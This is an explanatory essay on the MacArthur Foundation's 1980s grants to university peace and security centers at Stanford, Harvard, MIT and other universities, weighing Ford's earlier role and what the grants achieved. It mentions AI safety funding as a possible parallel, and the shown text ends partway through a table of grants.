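# The MacArthur Foundation's funding of university peace and security centers in the 1980s, and whether the model suits AI safety

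## University security research before 1984, and why MacArthur entered

In 1984 the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago, set up a program on international security. Its board committed $25 million over three years to research on war, nuclear weapons and arms control. All American foundations together then spent only some tens of millions a year on the subject. The money paid for research centers inside universities and for fellowships that drew young scholars into the field. It also paid individuals to do research and write, some of them journalists or activists with no university post. MacArthur kept funding such work, in changing forms, for about four decades.

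MacArthur founded few of the centers itself. The best-known ones, at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Cornell, were operating by the mid-1970s, largely with money from the Ford Foundation, then the biggest foundation in the country. MacArthur mainly strengthened existing centers and brought in more universities. Its program is therefore better evidence about strengthening centers than about starting them. That matters to anyone who wants to copy it, including funders of AI safety (research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm), who also support university centers.

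### Security studies and arms control

International security studies is the academic study of war, military force and how states avoid or manage conflict. *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (Walt, 1991) defines it more narrowly as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Before the Second World War, the subject belonged to soldiers and military historians. Civilians took it up because nuclear weapons raised a question that military experience could not answer: how can a state get any political use out of a weapon when firing it may bring about its own destruction?

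Most of the early answers date from what Walt calls the field's Golden Age, roughly 1955 to 1965. Economists, physicists and mathematicians worked them out alongside political scientists, often at think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, which began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces. They mainly developed the theory of deterrence, which explains how a threat to retaliate can prevent an attack and what makes such a threat believable. Walt argues that they had little evidence to work with, since much of the relevant information was secret and the only nuclear attacks had been those on Japan. He also argues that they took Soviet hostility for granted, so they studied how to make threats credible and seldom asked why an opponent would want to upset the status quo. He suspects that working for the Defense Department encouraged this narrowness.

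Arms control means agreements and practices that limit weapons or make their use less likely, without necessarily abolishing them. People supported it for partly conflicting reasons, which the biologist Joshua Lederberg described in Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, covering the year to February 1977. Some supporters thought weapons were evil in themselves and reluctantly accepted limits as a compromise on the way to general disarmament. Others hoped that treaties would grow into a law of nations and eventually a world government. Still others regarded arms control as a branch of military policy, reasoning that an agreement each side can verify may provide safety more reliably and at lower cost than building more weapons.

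Lederberg added the argument that the chief benefit of SALT, the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was the talks themselves, through which each side learned what the other needed to feel secure. He suspected that people made this argument because the treaty limits had disappointed them. The limits restrained the number of weapons, and both countries responded by improving their weapons faster. He also passed on the scholar Hedley Bull's objection that bargains between superpowers tend to freeze the existing distribution of power at the expense of smaller countries. A center for arms control research could therefore include people who disagreed about the purpose of the research.

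### Ford's money after 1973

Walt gives several causes for the field's decline, which began in the mid-1960s. Deterrence theorists had answered most of the questions their methods could answer. They had also trained few doctoral students, most of whom became consultants or officials rather than professors. The Vietnam War made the study of military affairs unfashionable on many campuses. Walt thinks the war's opponents were mistaken to neglect it, because they gave up the expertise they needed to contest the official case for the war. Better relations with the Soviet Union then made war seem a less urgent subject.

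Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament, worried that the people who understood arms control belonged to the generation of the Second World War, and he could not see who would replace them. McGeorge Bundy shared the worry and could act on it, because he had been president of the Ford Foundation since 1966. He had previously been a Harvard dean and President Kennedy's national security adviser. According to Harvard lore, the two men sketched a plan for university centers on a napkin, over martinis, at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Bundy made the matter a personal priority and bypassed much of Ford's usual procedure.

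In March 1973 Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard received the first and largest grant, about $3 million. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Stanford won similar support at about the same time. Ford said it wanted to train and support experts who could advise on arms control, and to renew the field's ideas. Harvard's new program paid for eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74, and by the following year it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four.

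Ford chose to fund university centers, research units that cross academic departments and have their own director, fellows and budget. There, physicists who knew how warheads and radars worked could work with political scientists who knew how governments behaved, and neither group had to persuade its home department that the subject deserved a post. Ford's money founded some centers and enlarged others. Cornell already had one, the Peace Studies Program, which the chemist Franklin Long had started in 1970.

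Four years later Ford went further at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School* reported a new gift that would turn Doty's existing program into a Center for Science and International Affairs within the university's school of government. The center would also publish the quarterly journal *International Security*. Ford had been making smaller annual grants since 1973, according to the Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, and part of the new money was a permanent endowment, which the university invests to provide income indefinitely. Harvard's center therefore had secure funding of its own seven years before MacArthur entered the field.

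Walt dates the revival of security studies to the mid-1970s. That matches the timing of Ford's grants, though the timing alone is weak evidence that the grants caused the revival. By his dating, MacArthur joined a recovery that was already about ten years old, and some of the growth people later credited to its program would probably have happened anyway.

### Why foundations moved in the early 1980s

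Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened by the time Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and his administration began a rapid weapons buildup. Some of its members talked about "limited" nuclear war. In a January 1986 Christian Science Monitor article, *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves*, a grant officer at a major foundation called this talk "very alarming" to anyone who understood the weapons. The newspaper attributed a surge of private money largely to that reaction.

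Public opposition to nuclear arms was growing too. A movement for a "nuclear freeze", a halt to the further development of nuclear arms, held its first rally in 1981 and drew a very large crowd to New York in 1982. Foundation grants to anti-nuclear groups had helped the movement develop. *Give Peace a Grant*, a hostile account from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, says Ford and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million on such groups between 1974 and 1982. It also says the Ploughshares Fund, which pools donations for disarmament and peace groups, started in 1981.

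The Monitor counted at least 74 foundations active in the area. Their grants rose by more than 200 percent between 1982 and 1984, to $52 million, which implies a 1982 total of about $17 million at most. The 1984 total was still less than one percent of what the country's 22,000 private foundations gave away. Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the older large foundations, opened a program called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983 and supported the groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, so MacArthur was not the first of the new funders to support the three universities it would favor.

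A survey by the Forum Institute in Washington, cited in the Monitor, found that almost three quarters of the money paid for expert, think-tank work rather than public information or citizen diplomacy. Foundation officers avoided the words "peace" and "disarmament". Arthur Singer of the Sloan Foundation told the Monitor that his colleagues did not consider themselves part of the peace movement and wanted to help the country understand the nuclear age. Colleges that taught peace studies to undergraduates got little of the money. George Lopez, who ran such a program at Earlham College, estimated that eight in ten programs had no outside support. When MacArthur entered the field in 1984 by funding work at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, it was following the usual practice of other foundations.

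MacArthur also entered because the field was aging. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater), a conversation published by the foundation, Kennette Benedict, who directed the program from 1991 to 2005, says many young people had stayed out of international security after Vietnam because they were fed up with American policy. By her account, those who remained thought mostly in terms of deterrence, and with few newcomers the field seemed stuck in one way of thinking.

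Benedict's account is somewhat at odds with Walt's description of a revival under way since the mid-1970s, but both can be right. Ford's fellows of the 1970s were still junior in 1984, and Walt wrote in 1991 that a large successor generation had appeared only recently. Benedict is also describing a shortage of different views, which can persist while a field grows. Still, she was an insider recalling events decades later, and her account makes the gap that MacArthur filled look larger than Ford's record suggests.

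### Two years of planning

Three members of MacArthur's board, none of them a political scientist, spent two years designing the program. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer and president emeritus of MIT, had been science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Murray Gell-Mann was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Jonas Salk had developed the first polio vaccine. According to Wiesner in *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* (Physics Today, June 1985), they wanted to put institutions already doing important work on a sounder financial footing, and to draw in more institutions and people from a wider range of disciplines. Wiesner said that institutions doing security research had never been well funded compared with the natural sciences, "except for those that are captive of the Defense Department."

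Wiesner's remark explains much of the case for private money. Bundy likewise complained in 1984 that a very large part of the work was done inside government or at government expense, and that agencies do not always reward unwelcome findings. A foundation can fund research that agencies might not welcome. But Wiesner's remark does not cover whether researchers would be any freer of the foundation's own preferences.

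To run the program, Wiesner recruited Ruth Adams, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which physicists had founded to warn the public about nuclear weapons. She served as the planning panel's staff director while still editing the *Bulletin*, then left the magazine to manage the program full time. In 1957 she had attended the first of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss nuclear danger. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, she brought the Pugwash habit of talking across borders to the program.

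During the first year, Wiesner, Adams and an advisory panel argued over whether the program should concentrate on nuclear weapons, which had caused the alarm, or also cover the underlying causes of war. A narrow program would be easier to run and judge, but a broad one would address the weakness Walt found in the Golden Age, when analysts studied the weapons closely and paid little attention to the conflict behind them. The planners chose what the foundation calls a flexible approach, believing that people from different disciplines would produce more creative solutions. Adams encouraged work on security even by anthropologists, sociologists and scholars of literature.

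Not everyone in the field would have agreed with her. Walt's definition includes the causes of war, but he warned that stretching "security" to cover poverty, disease or pollution would destroy the subject's coherence. MacArthur's program later expanded to environmental sustainability and migration. Benedict still thinks that attention to the weapons alone has kept people from seeing the tensions that make them dangerous.

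Wiesner hoped that graduate students and postdoctoral fellows would ask "rude questions" and so force established scholars to consider new ones. The budget reflected this view of how the field would change.

### The first round

MacArthur announced its first grants on January 24, 1985. UCSD's press release about one of them, *The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation has been awarded a grant* (1985), reports that 25 American programs received money. The foundation's database lists the grants under 1984, which is why some accounts date the program's start to 1984 and others to 1985.

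Adams told Physics Today that MacArthur's funding had five components. MacArthur supported the existing major centers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and encouraged other universities, including Michigan, Maryland and Chicago, to do more. It paid for fellowships for young scholars. It funded the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to study how interdisciplinary work on security could best expand. It also gave some support abroad, for example to the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex in England.

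The three leading centers each received $250,000 a year for three years. These were institutional grants, which a center may spend largely as it sees fit rather than on one named project, but this freedom had limits. The MacArthur Foundation's database page for the MIT grant, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Office of Sponsored Programs*, gives the purpose of MIT's $750,000 as graduate fellowships and collaboration among researchers from different fields.

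The largest single grant, $6.24 million, went to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a New York body that organizes social science research, to pay for five years of fellowships. Each year, 32 were to go to doctoral students and recent PhDs and two to people in mid-career.

Activist organizations got very little. Wiesner said this was partly because there were too many of them. Physics Today named one clear exception, the research and education fund of the Federation of American Scientists. At least one other recipient was from outside research. MacArthur Foundation's *Committee for National Security* lists $150,000 to that Washington group for work on public understanding of security issues. For comparison, MacArthur Foundation's *University of Maryland, College Park* lists what one second-tier university received.

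| Recipient | Amount | Term | Per year | Share of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science Research Council | $6.24 million | 5 years | $1.25 million | 25% |
| Harvard, MIT and Stanford together | $2.25 million | 3 years | $750,000 | 9% |
| University of Maryland | $300,000 | 3 years | $100,000 | 1.2% |
| University of California institute | $300,000 | 3 years | $100,000 | 1.2% |
| Federation of American Scientists Fund | $300,000 | 3 years | $100,000 | 1.2% |
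| Committee for National Security | $150,000 | 3 years | $50,000 | 0.6% |

A program that people associate with university centers thus put more into one fellowship scheme than into its three leading centers. The grants ran for different lengths of time, which exaggerates the gap, but three years' worth of the SSRC grant still comes to about $3.7 million, or 15 percent of the budget, well above the centers' 9 percent. The center grants also paid for graduate fellowships, so the total share for young scholars was higher still.

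But the comparison covers only those three centers. If most of the other programs received about as much as Maryland, university centers together received roughly $8 million or $9 million, more than the SSRC did.

Physics Today reported that MacArthur doubled all foundation spending on international security, but $25 million over three years is about $8 million a year, which would add only about a sixth to the Monitor's $52 million. The doubling is consistent with the $52 million if that total already includes MacArthur's multi-year grants, counted in full in the year of award, as they are in the foundation's own database. Adams's claim was narrower. She said in The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift* that the awards doubled private funds for academic institutions. That base was smaller, so $8 million a year could plausibly have doubled it.

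The program soon outgrew its first budget. In Adams's seven years as director, it gave $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of $19 million a year and about $200,000 per recipient.

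## Stanford, Harvard and MIT: three equal grants

Stanford, Harvard and MIT each got $250,000 a year with few conditions, though Physics Today reported that the foundation would watch the results closely. In January 1985 Harvard already had an endowed center and a leading journal, while Stanford's center was only twenty months old. MIT had a graduate program and professors of physics, engineering and political science who worked on weapons or war.

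The three universities received equal grants, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the setting matters. The test is only rough because Ford and Carnegie were also funding work at all three.

MacArthur's grant to the SSRC works out at about $37,000 a fellowship. At that price, $250,000 would pay for roughly seven fellows a year and nothing else. That would be a noticeable addition to an existing center, but it is too little to build a new one.

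### Stanford

In the conversation published by Benedict and colleagues, Benedict says Stanford's center was "a tiny little program" when MacArthur began supporting it, and that it grew and became more visible with the foundation's help.

Sources disagree about when the Stanford center was founded. The center, now known as CISAC, traces its origins to an undergraduate course that began in 1970, and Stanford formally established it on May 16, 1983. The MacArthur Foundation's grants database page, *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*, gives 1986 as the founding year in three grant descriptions, but it also lists a grant to the center in 1984. The center's own history includes no event in 1986 that would explain the foundation's date, so it is probably a mistake that staff copied from one description to the next.

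The course came out of the Vietnam War. John Lewis, a political scientist who studied China, had moved to Stanford from Cornell in 1968. He gave a talk on the war to several hundred employees of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory. Its director, Wolfgang Panofsky, told him afterwards that students needed a proper course on such things. Students were then learning most of what they knew at teach-ins, mass meetings about the war. The two men joined forces with John Barton, a law professor.

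About 300 students took the course the first time. Speakers at the center's anniversary celebration recalled that Lewis covered deterrence theory, Panofsky and fellow physicist Sidney Drell explained the weapons, and Barton taught nonproliferation, the effort to keep more countries from acquiring them (CISAC, 2009). Two historians dealt with Europe, and Joshua Lederberg taught chemical and biological warfare. At one point the course had 23 teachers. Their textbook appeared in 1976. Gloria Duffy, a fellow in the 1980s who edited its second edition with Coit Blacker, said universities across the English-speaking world used it.

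Ford paid for most of the early steps. It gave Stanford a grant in 1973 to develop the course and the textbook, and a five-year grant in 1974 for training, research and outreach. In 1978 it contributed endowment money, which Stanford finished matching from other funds in 1983. Stanford established the center that same year, with Lewis and Drell as its first co-directors. So Ford and Stanford had paid to make the center permanent well before MacArthur's first grant.

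"Tiny" fairly describes the office. In the 1980s the center worked out of Galvez House, where one administrator, Gerri Bowman, did work that by a colleague's count occupied four people in 2009. But nearly twenty professors had been teaching the course together by the mid-1970s, more than most programs with so small a staff could call on. Benedict was also describing a period before she joined MacArthur, which was in 1987 according to Schwartz's profile for the Ploughshares Fund. She may have known the program at first hand, since she had taken her doctorate at Stanford in another part of political science, or she may have been repeating what people at the foundation told her.

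Some of the center's best-known people had also arrived before the MacArthur grant. Condoleezza Rice, later secretary of state, was a fellow between 1980 and 1982, along with Duffy, Janne Nolan and Cindy Roberts. William Perry came in 1981, straight from a senior job at the Pentagon. He had gone to thank Lewis for advice about China, and Lewis walked him down the hall to an empty office and told him it was his. Perry later became secretary of defense, and Duffy served under him as a deputy assistant secretary. MacArthur's money may have helped the center keep such people or bring them back between government jobs.

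The center grew after 1983 for several reasons. Carnegie gave it a grant that year to bring in mid-career scientists, who until then had few chances to learn the politics of arms control. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* described the scheme in 1987, when it was three years old. Drell said he wanted to "restock the talent pool" of scientists who could act as critics or consultants. About half of the science fellows changed careers as a result. One, the particle physicist Benoit Morel, had planned to return to theoretical work in Europe but decided against it. Sally Ride, the first American woman in space, was due to join in October 1987.

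Drell also fought to get regular faculty posts for people who did policy work, including Blacker, Ride and the weapons analyst Theodore Postol. These posts may have mattered more than any single grant, because universities normally pay professors' salaries and keep paying them after a foundation's funding ends. More fellows came from abroad, including Japan, China and Israel, and the center could work far more closely with Soviet scholars after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Gorbachev praised its efforts when he spoke at Stanford in 1990.

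Duffy gives the Reagan administration much of the credit, because the talk that had alarmed foundation officers and the halting of most arms control negotiations created a demand for serious analysis. So did the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan announced in 1983 to shoot down incoming missiles, on which Drell wrote papers and testified to Congress. Speaking at a birthday party, Duffy says the center's work became the basis for cancelling the program. That is a large claim, since the end of the Cold War, the cost and the technical difficulty would all have weighed against the plan even if Stanford had published nothing.

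MacArthur's own contribution is harder to determine. The foundation recorded nearly the same purpose for Stanford's $750,000 grant as for MIT's. Its page for the center lists no further grants until 1993, but MacArthur also funded a different Stanford unit during that time. MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Walter H. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center* lists $246,000 in 1986 for an arms control project on peace and cooperation in the Asian-Pacific region.

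That project is probably the clearest result of MacArthur's funding at Stanford. The database lists nearly $2.9 million in grants for it, or for successors with almost the same name, ending with a final award in 2015. Lewis had opened contacts with Chinese specialists before 1986, and during the 1980s he led a delegation to China almost every year. Perry, by then a former secretary of defense, said such unofficial meetings had given the government something to build on when official talks began. MacArthur's money kept this work going for almost thirty years, much longer than its three-year grant to the center suggested.

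Accounts from MacArthur and Stanford differ on the foundation's role in the center as a whole. Benedict, from the foundation's side, lists Stanford among the places that developed with MacArthur's help. In its short history, CISAC credits Ford and Carnegie by name but not MacArthur. Duffy's recollections of the 1980s are about people and politics, and she names no grant that supported the center. Centers do not always record who paid their running costs, and their histories are less likely to mention a grant for graduate students than one that paid for the founding. Still, MacArthur most likely helped an already secure center grow somewhat faster.

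### Harvard

Harvard also received $750,000. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1985 that $300,000 would fund graduate research, $150,000 the journal, and $300,000 a new Society of Fellows for students of foreign regions and international affairs. Only the journal's share certainly reached the Center for Science and International Affairs, the arms control center that Paul Doty had started with Ford's money. The office of Harvard's president, Derek Bok, was still deciding how to distribute the graduate fellowships.

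The $300,000 for the Society of Fellows is the easiest part to judge. A donor, Ira Kukin, had given the society $10 million two months earlier, so MacArthur added three percent to that. Henry Rosovsky, the former dean who was organizing the society, said it was still in the planning stage even with both gifts. MacArthur's grant is very unlikely to have decided whether the society came into being.

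The journal was *International Security*, though the Crimson called it *International Affairs*, which is the name of an old British journal. Adams told the newspaper that very few of the awards went to publications and that this journal was the most important in the field. Doty had started it in 1976 against the advice of colleagues who saw little market for it. According to Belfer Center's *Paul Doty's Legacy Lives on Through Influential Journal*, he also turned down a suggestion to name it "National Security", because he did not want it to take the side of one country. (The center has carried the Belfer name since 1997.)

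Stephen Flanagan, the center's assistant director, said the $150,000 would let the center keep up the journal's quality without draining the endowment. The center had evidently been supporting the journal partly from its own capital, so MacArthur's $50,000 a year freed money for other uses. The grant was officially for the journal, but its real effect was whatever the center did with that money, and nobody can now say what that was.

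Harvard's president and deans had valued the endowment for much the same freedom. When Ford promised it in 1977, an associate dean, Ira Jackson, told The Harvard Crimson that the center would no longer have to do "job shop" studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. The center already had the independence that institutional grants are supposed to provide when MacArthur helped it in 1985.

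MacArthur funded the journal again after the first round. MacArthur Foundation's *Harvard University, Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* lists $150,000 in 1987 for two years of editorial operations, 50% more per year than in the first round, and a final $25,000 in 1991. Including the 1985 money, the total is $325,000. The page also lists $98,500 in 1988 for the Nuclear Crisis Project. It omits the first-round grant, which is another reason not to rely on a single page of the database.

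*International Security* flourished. By 2012 it was receiving nearly 300 submissions a year for about 20 places, and it regularly ranked first or second among more than 70 journals of international affairs. Stephen Walt published an influential article on alliances there in 1985. The Belfer Center's *International Security Celebrates 25 Years* names John Mearsheimer, Barry Posen and Scott Sagan among the scholars whose early work the journal published. It also quotes Kenneth Waltz, probably the most influential international relations theorist of his generation, who thought the journal was the best in the field.

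MacArthur backed a journal that was already succeeding and helped it stay good through the late 1980s, which is a reasonable thing for a foundation to do but different from making the journal. Some of the journal's most admired articles, on the origins of the First World War, came out in the summer of 1984, before the foundation had announced any grants. Adams praised the journal in the same interview in which she explained why she was supporting it. Steven Miller, who became its editor-in-chief, had been on the staff since 1979. Another long-serving editor, Sean Lynn-Jones, arrived in 1987, the same year as a grant for editorial operations, but the dates alone do not prove a connection.

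Benedict's stronger claim, that MacArthur gave "some of the first funding" to the center in 1984, is wrong. Ford had committed about $7 million by 1977, and Carnegie had also funded the center before MacArthur did. The journal's $150,000 is about two percent of Ford's total. Even if the whole $750,000 had gone to the center, it would have been about eleven percent of Ford's total and would have come more than a decade after the center began. Perhaps Benedict meant that Harvard's center was among the first things MacArthur funded, which is true.

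Harvard's center was doing well before MacArthur began funding it. In June 1982 Antony Blinken, then a student and later secretary of state, reported in the Crimson article *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School* that the center had about two dozen scholars and professionals in residence. About 35 percent of its research fellows went on to work in Washington, on congressional staffs or in departments such as Defense. A Ford spokesman called the center "clearly one of, if not the dominant one in its field". Joseph Nye, a professor of government there, had helped write a major study of nuclear power that the Carter administration adopted, and had then joined that administration to work on nonproliferation.

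Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race, told Blinken that such centers have intensely personal characters, so an outsider cannot predict how they will develop. He thought that a center was most useful as a serious critic of policy, and that some centers tried too hard to find creative uses for nuclear weapons. Doty admitted that his own center leaned towards arms control, while his deputy Michael Nacht took pride in seeming dovish to hawks and hawkish to doves. A foundation that gives a center money without conditions is in effect trusting the director's judgment. At Harvard, Nye succeeded Doty as director in 1984.

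The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997* describes how the center widened its idea of security under Nye to include more social and economic questions. MacArthur's planners had wanted this change, but the report connects it with the Avoiding Nuclear War Project, which shared its name with the Carnegie program that had funded Harvard's group in 1983. Although MacArthur supported the center, most of the credit for the change belongs elsewhere.

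### MIT

MIT set up a new faculty committee to divide its grant rather than passing the money to an existing center. Eugene Skolnikoff, director of the Center for International Studies, and Carl Kaysen, director of the Program in Science, Technology and Society, led the committee. Its members included the political scientists Donald Blackmer and George Rathjens, the physicist Philip Morrison and the electrical engineer Jack Ruina. Kaysen had been one of the consultants who advised the Ford Foundation on its arms control grants in 1973.

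Ruina already ran the obvious candidate for the money, the Defense and Arms Control Studies Program, which had begun in 1976. The MIT Security Studies Program's *History* traces it to the security courses William Kaufmann had taught in the political science department since the 1960s, the nuclear weapons seminars Ruina and Rathjens had opened to the whole institute, and Ford's new funding for university centers. Ruina had earlier directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and many of the first professors had also worked in government.

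The committee suited MacArthur's aim of collaboration between fields. No single director controlled the money, and a physicist and an engineer helped decide how to spend it alongside the political scientists. The arrangement also makes the results hard to trace, because small grants from a committee tend to be absorbed into other people's projects. MIT had a further advantage because its former president, Jerome Wiesner, had helped design MacArthur's program, though all three universities were obvious choices on merit and Carnegie had chosen the same ones.

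The best evidence that the foundation was satisfied with MIT's work is its next grant. The MacArthur Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Program on International Peace and Security* lists $1 million in 1988 for the Center for International Studies, to fund fellowships in peace and security studies and related research over five years. That is $200,000 a year, a fifth less than before, but the grant ran two years longer. The longer term matters for fellowships because a doctorate takes more than three years, and a department with a five-year grant can promise a student support for most of a degree.

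The MacArthur Foundation made smaller project grants in the years between. Its main MIT page lists $30,000 in 1985 for a summer institute on the technical problems of disarmament, $25,000 in 1986 for a joint project with Harvard on science and technology in the Soviet Union, and $88,000 in 1987 for a computer model that people could use to analyze cuts in nuclear weapons.

The most interesting of the small grants went to a course for officials. In 1984 Mitzi Wertheim, a former Navy official, and Jake Stewart, a naval officer, met at a conference and found they were both unhappy with how the American security establishment understood other countries. Stewart was thinking especially of the Marines killed in the bombing at Beirut airport the year before, whose commander, he believed, had not understood the society around him. They took the idea for the course to Suzanne Berger, a political scientist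 at MIT, who was teaching graduate students to compare different explanations of the same events.

Berger built the course around four such explanations, which the founders called liberal, Marxist, cultural and realist. The aim was to teach rising officers and civilian officials to notice which assumptions they were using, and then to try others. MIT Seminar XXI's *Founder's Message* says the first session opened in September 1986 at a country estate in Maryland. The class then met about once a month until May. Most sessions covered a different country or region, including Iran, Libya, China and the Soviet Union. Rice was one of the teachers for the session on the Soviet Union.

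MacArthur, Rockefeller, Carnegie and Sloan paid for the first year of Seminar XXI so that participants could attend free. MacArthur's database lists two grants for the seminar in 1987, of $25,000 and $10,000. It also lists $50,000 in 1985 for an experimental course on political and societal change for "future decision-makers", which is very probably the same seminar at the planning stage. The founders told the armed services that from the second year they would have to pay for their own people if they found the course useful, and the services did. After twenty years the seminar had taken more than 1,200 fellows and doubled in size, and it still could not meet demand.

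Of everything MacArthur supported at the three universities in the 1980s, this comes closest to a textbook use of foundation money. The foundations took the risk of funding an untested idea for a year, and then the beneficiaries took over the cost. It helped that these were government departments with training budgets, whereas doctoral research on arms control had no such ready buyer.

It is less clear whether the course improved policy. General Max Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, asked the founders at the start how they would know if they had succeeded. They replied that in ten to fifteen years graduates would be able to describe options they had found because of the course. Two decades later the founders conceded that no graduate had put it in quite those terms, though they thought things were heading in the right direction. They could point to alumni in senior posts, including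 two generals, both former fellows, one of whom relieved the other in command in western Iraq in 2004. But the services had sent officers they already considered their best, and many of them would have risen anyway.

### Fellows, books and alumni in office

Adding up MacArthur's security grants to the three universities from 1984 to 1991 produces totals that are much less equal than the first round.

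| | Stanford | Harvard | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching or research program begins | 1970 | 1973 | 1976 |
| First-round grant | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Later grants, 1985–91 | $246,000 | $273,500 | $1,228,000 |
| Total, 1984–91 | $996,000 | $1,023,500 | $1,978,000 |

These are minimum figures, since further grants may be listed under other units of each university. By this count, MIT received about twice as much as either of the others. The larger sums also went to general fellowships, whereas Stanford's and Harvard's later grants were mostly for a named project or the journal. In the 1990s MIT's support also shifted toward specific projects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Defense and Arms Control Studies Program* lists six grants from 1992 to 2000, worth $793,000, mostly for specific studies of missile defense and nuclear forces.

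The number of people trained is the fairest measure of the grants, because training was their purpose. Benedict (1989), in *Funding Peace Studies*, described long-term investment in young scholars and professionals as the foundation's distinctive contribution. However, the available counts cover several decades and all funders. Harvard's security program had nearly 600 fellows between 1973 and 2012, an average of about fifteen a year. MIT's program has produced 128 doctorates and about 82 master's degrees since 1976, or roughly three doctorates a year. At that rate, MIT would have produced about two dozen PhDs during MacArthur's first eight years, and some of those students would have had other support.

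The Harvard numbers don't show a jump in the 1980s either. The program had 21 research fellows in 1974–75, the center had about two dozen people in residence in 1982, and by 2012 it was taking more than 40 fellows a year. Some of that growth may have come in the 1980s, but the center's annual report says it grew fastest in the mid-1990s, under a later director, Graham Allison, and attributes this partly to a new endowment from the Belfer family.

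Seminar XXI had the largest total, with 1,200 fellows in twenty years, or about 60 a year, for perhaps $85,000 of MacArthur's money. The low cost per person that these figures imply means very little, because others paid after the first year and a colonel who attends a monthly class has not had the same training as someone who spends five years on a doctorate.

Books and articles are also hard to attribute to the grants. Both editions of Stanford's textbook, from 1976 and 1984, came out before MacArthur announced its grants. If *International Security* was printing about 20 articles a year in the 1980s, MacArthur helped pay to edit roughly a hundred of them. Their authors mostly got their salaries and fellowships from elsewhere.

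The remaining measure is the number of former fellows in government, which centers like to cite. The figure of 35 percent for Harvard fellows who went to Washington predates MacArthur's funding. Doty also told Blinken that traffic between the center and the government had slowed under Reagan because little was happening in arms control. The number therefore depends heavily on who wins elections, and a foundation that judged its grants by it in the mid-1980s would have been disappointed for reasons that had nothing to do with the fellows. Doty and Nacht themselves warned that links between a university center and a particular policy are often hard to identify.

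Perry said in 2009 that people build intellectual capital at a place like Stanford's center and later spend it in government. Duffy similarly thought that the investments of the 1980s had produced results in the 1990s. If they are right, a three-year grant will nearly always look unproductive when it expires. But a funder could use the same reasoning to excuse any grant, by saying that the results are still to come.

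The strongest case for the centers may be what happened at Stanford when interest in security studies declined. The end of the Cold War upset the plans of several fellows at the center, whose dissertations were about conditions that no longer existed. At about the same time, Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons at the center, had an offer from a rival university and asked for advice. A Stanford dean told him that security problems were more or less over and that he should change fields. A senior colleague suggested going somewhere that made interdisciplinary research easier. His colleagues at the center told him to stay. He did, and he later became its co-director.

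## Cornell, Maryland and other universities, and what remained when grants ended

MacArthur's planners also wanted universities outside the leading three to take up the subject. In the first round, Cornell, Maryland, Michigan, Chicago and the University of California's institute at San Diego each got $300,000 over three years, two fifths of what Stanford, Harvard or MIT received. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University*, *University of Michigan* and *University of Chicago*, these grants had the same purpose as MIT's, including support for graduate students. Each university's $100,000 a year would have paid for two or three students at the cost per fellowship implied by the SSRC grant.

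The San Diego institute had opened only in 1983. According to UCSD, the institute's director, the physicist Herbert York, planned to spend the money mainly on two kinds of doctoral fellowship, one for students in any discipline whose work bore on avoiding large wars, especially nuclear war, and one for a year abroad at a major research center in the field. The Harvard Crimson also named Illinois and Berkeley among the first recipients, without giving amounts. The Berkeley grant may be the San Diego grant under another name, since the institute served every University of California campus.

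### Eight universities at $200,000 a year

In 1987 and 1988 the foundation made larger, longer grants than before. Cornell, Maryland, Michigan and Illinois each got $800,000 over four years, and Chicago, Indiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin each got $1 million over five. Each of the eight grants came to $200,000 a year, which is also what MIT got from 1988, so the foundation apparently applied a standard rate whatever a university's record in the field. Most of the money was for "institutional fellowships", which a university awards to its own students and visitors, and for related research.

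The grants' subject matter was already broadening. MacArthur Foundation's *University of Wisconsin* gives the theme of Wisconsin's grant as the Third World's relationship to international peace and cooperation. But Maryland got a further $400,000 in 1987 for the Nuclear History Project, a multinational effort to record how nuclear weapons had affected national policies.

Six of the eight universities are in the Midwest, MacArthur's home region. The MacArthur Foundation's *American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Midwest Center* lists two more grants, in 1987 and 1990, for a consortium that held workshops and conferences for the region's security scholars.

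| University | Center or program began | First round | Grant of 1987–88 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 1970 | $300,000 | $800,000 | Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies |
| Illinois | 1978 | amount unclear | $800,000 | Program in Arms Control & Domestic and International Security |
| University of California | 1983 | $300,000 | none found | Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation |
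| Maryland | by 1987 | $300,000 | $800,000 | Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland |
| Michigan | by 1987 | $300,000 | $800,000 | no later security grant found |
| Chicago | by 1988 | $300,000 | $1 million | last MacArthur grant in 1997 |
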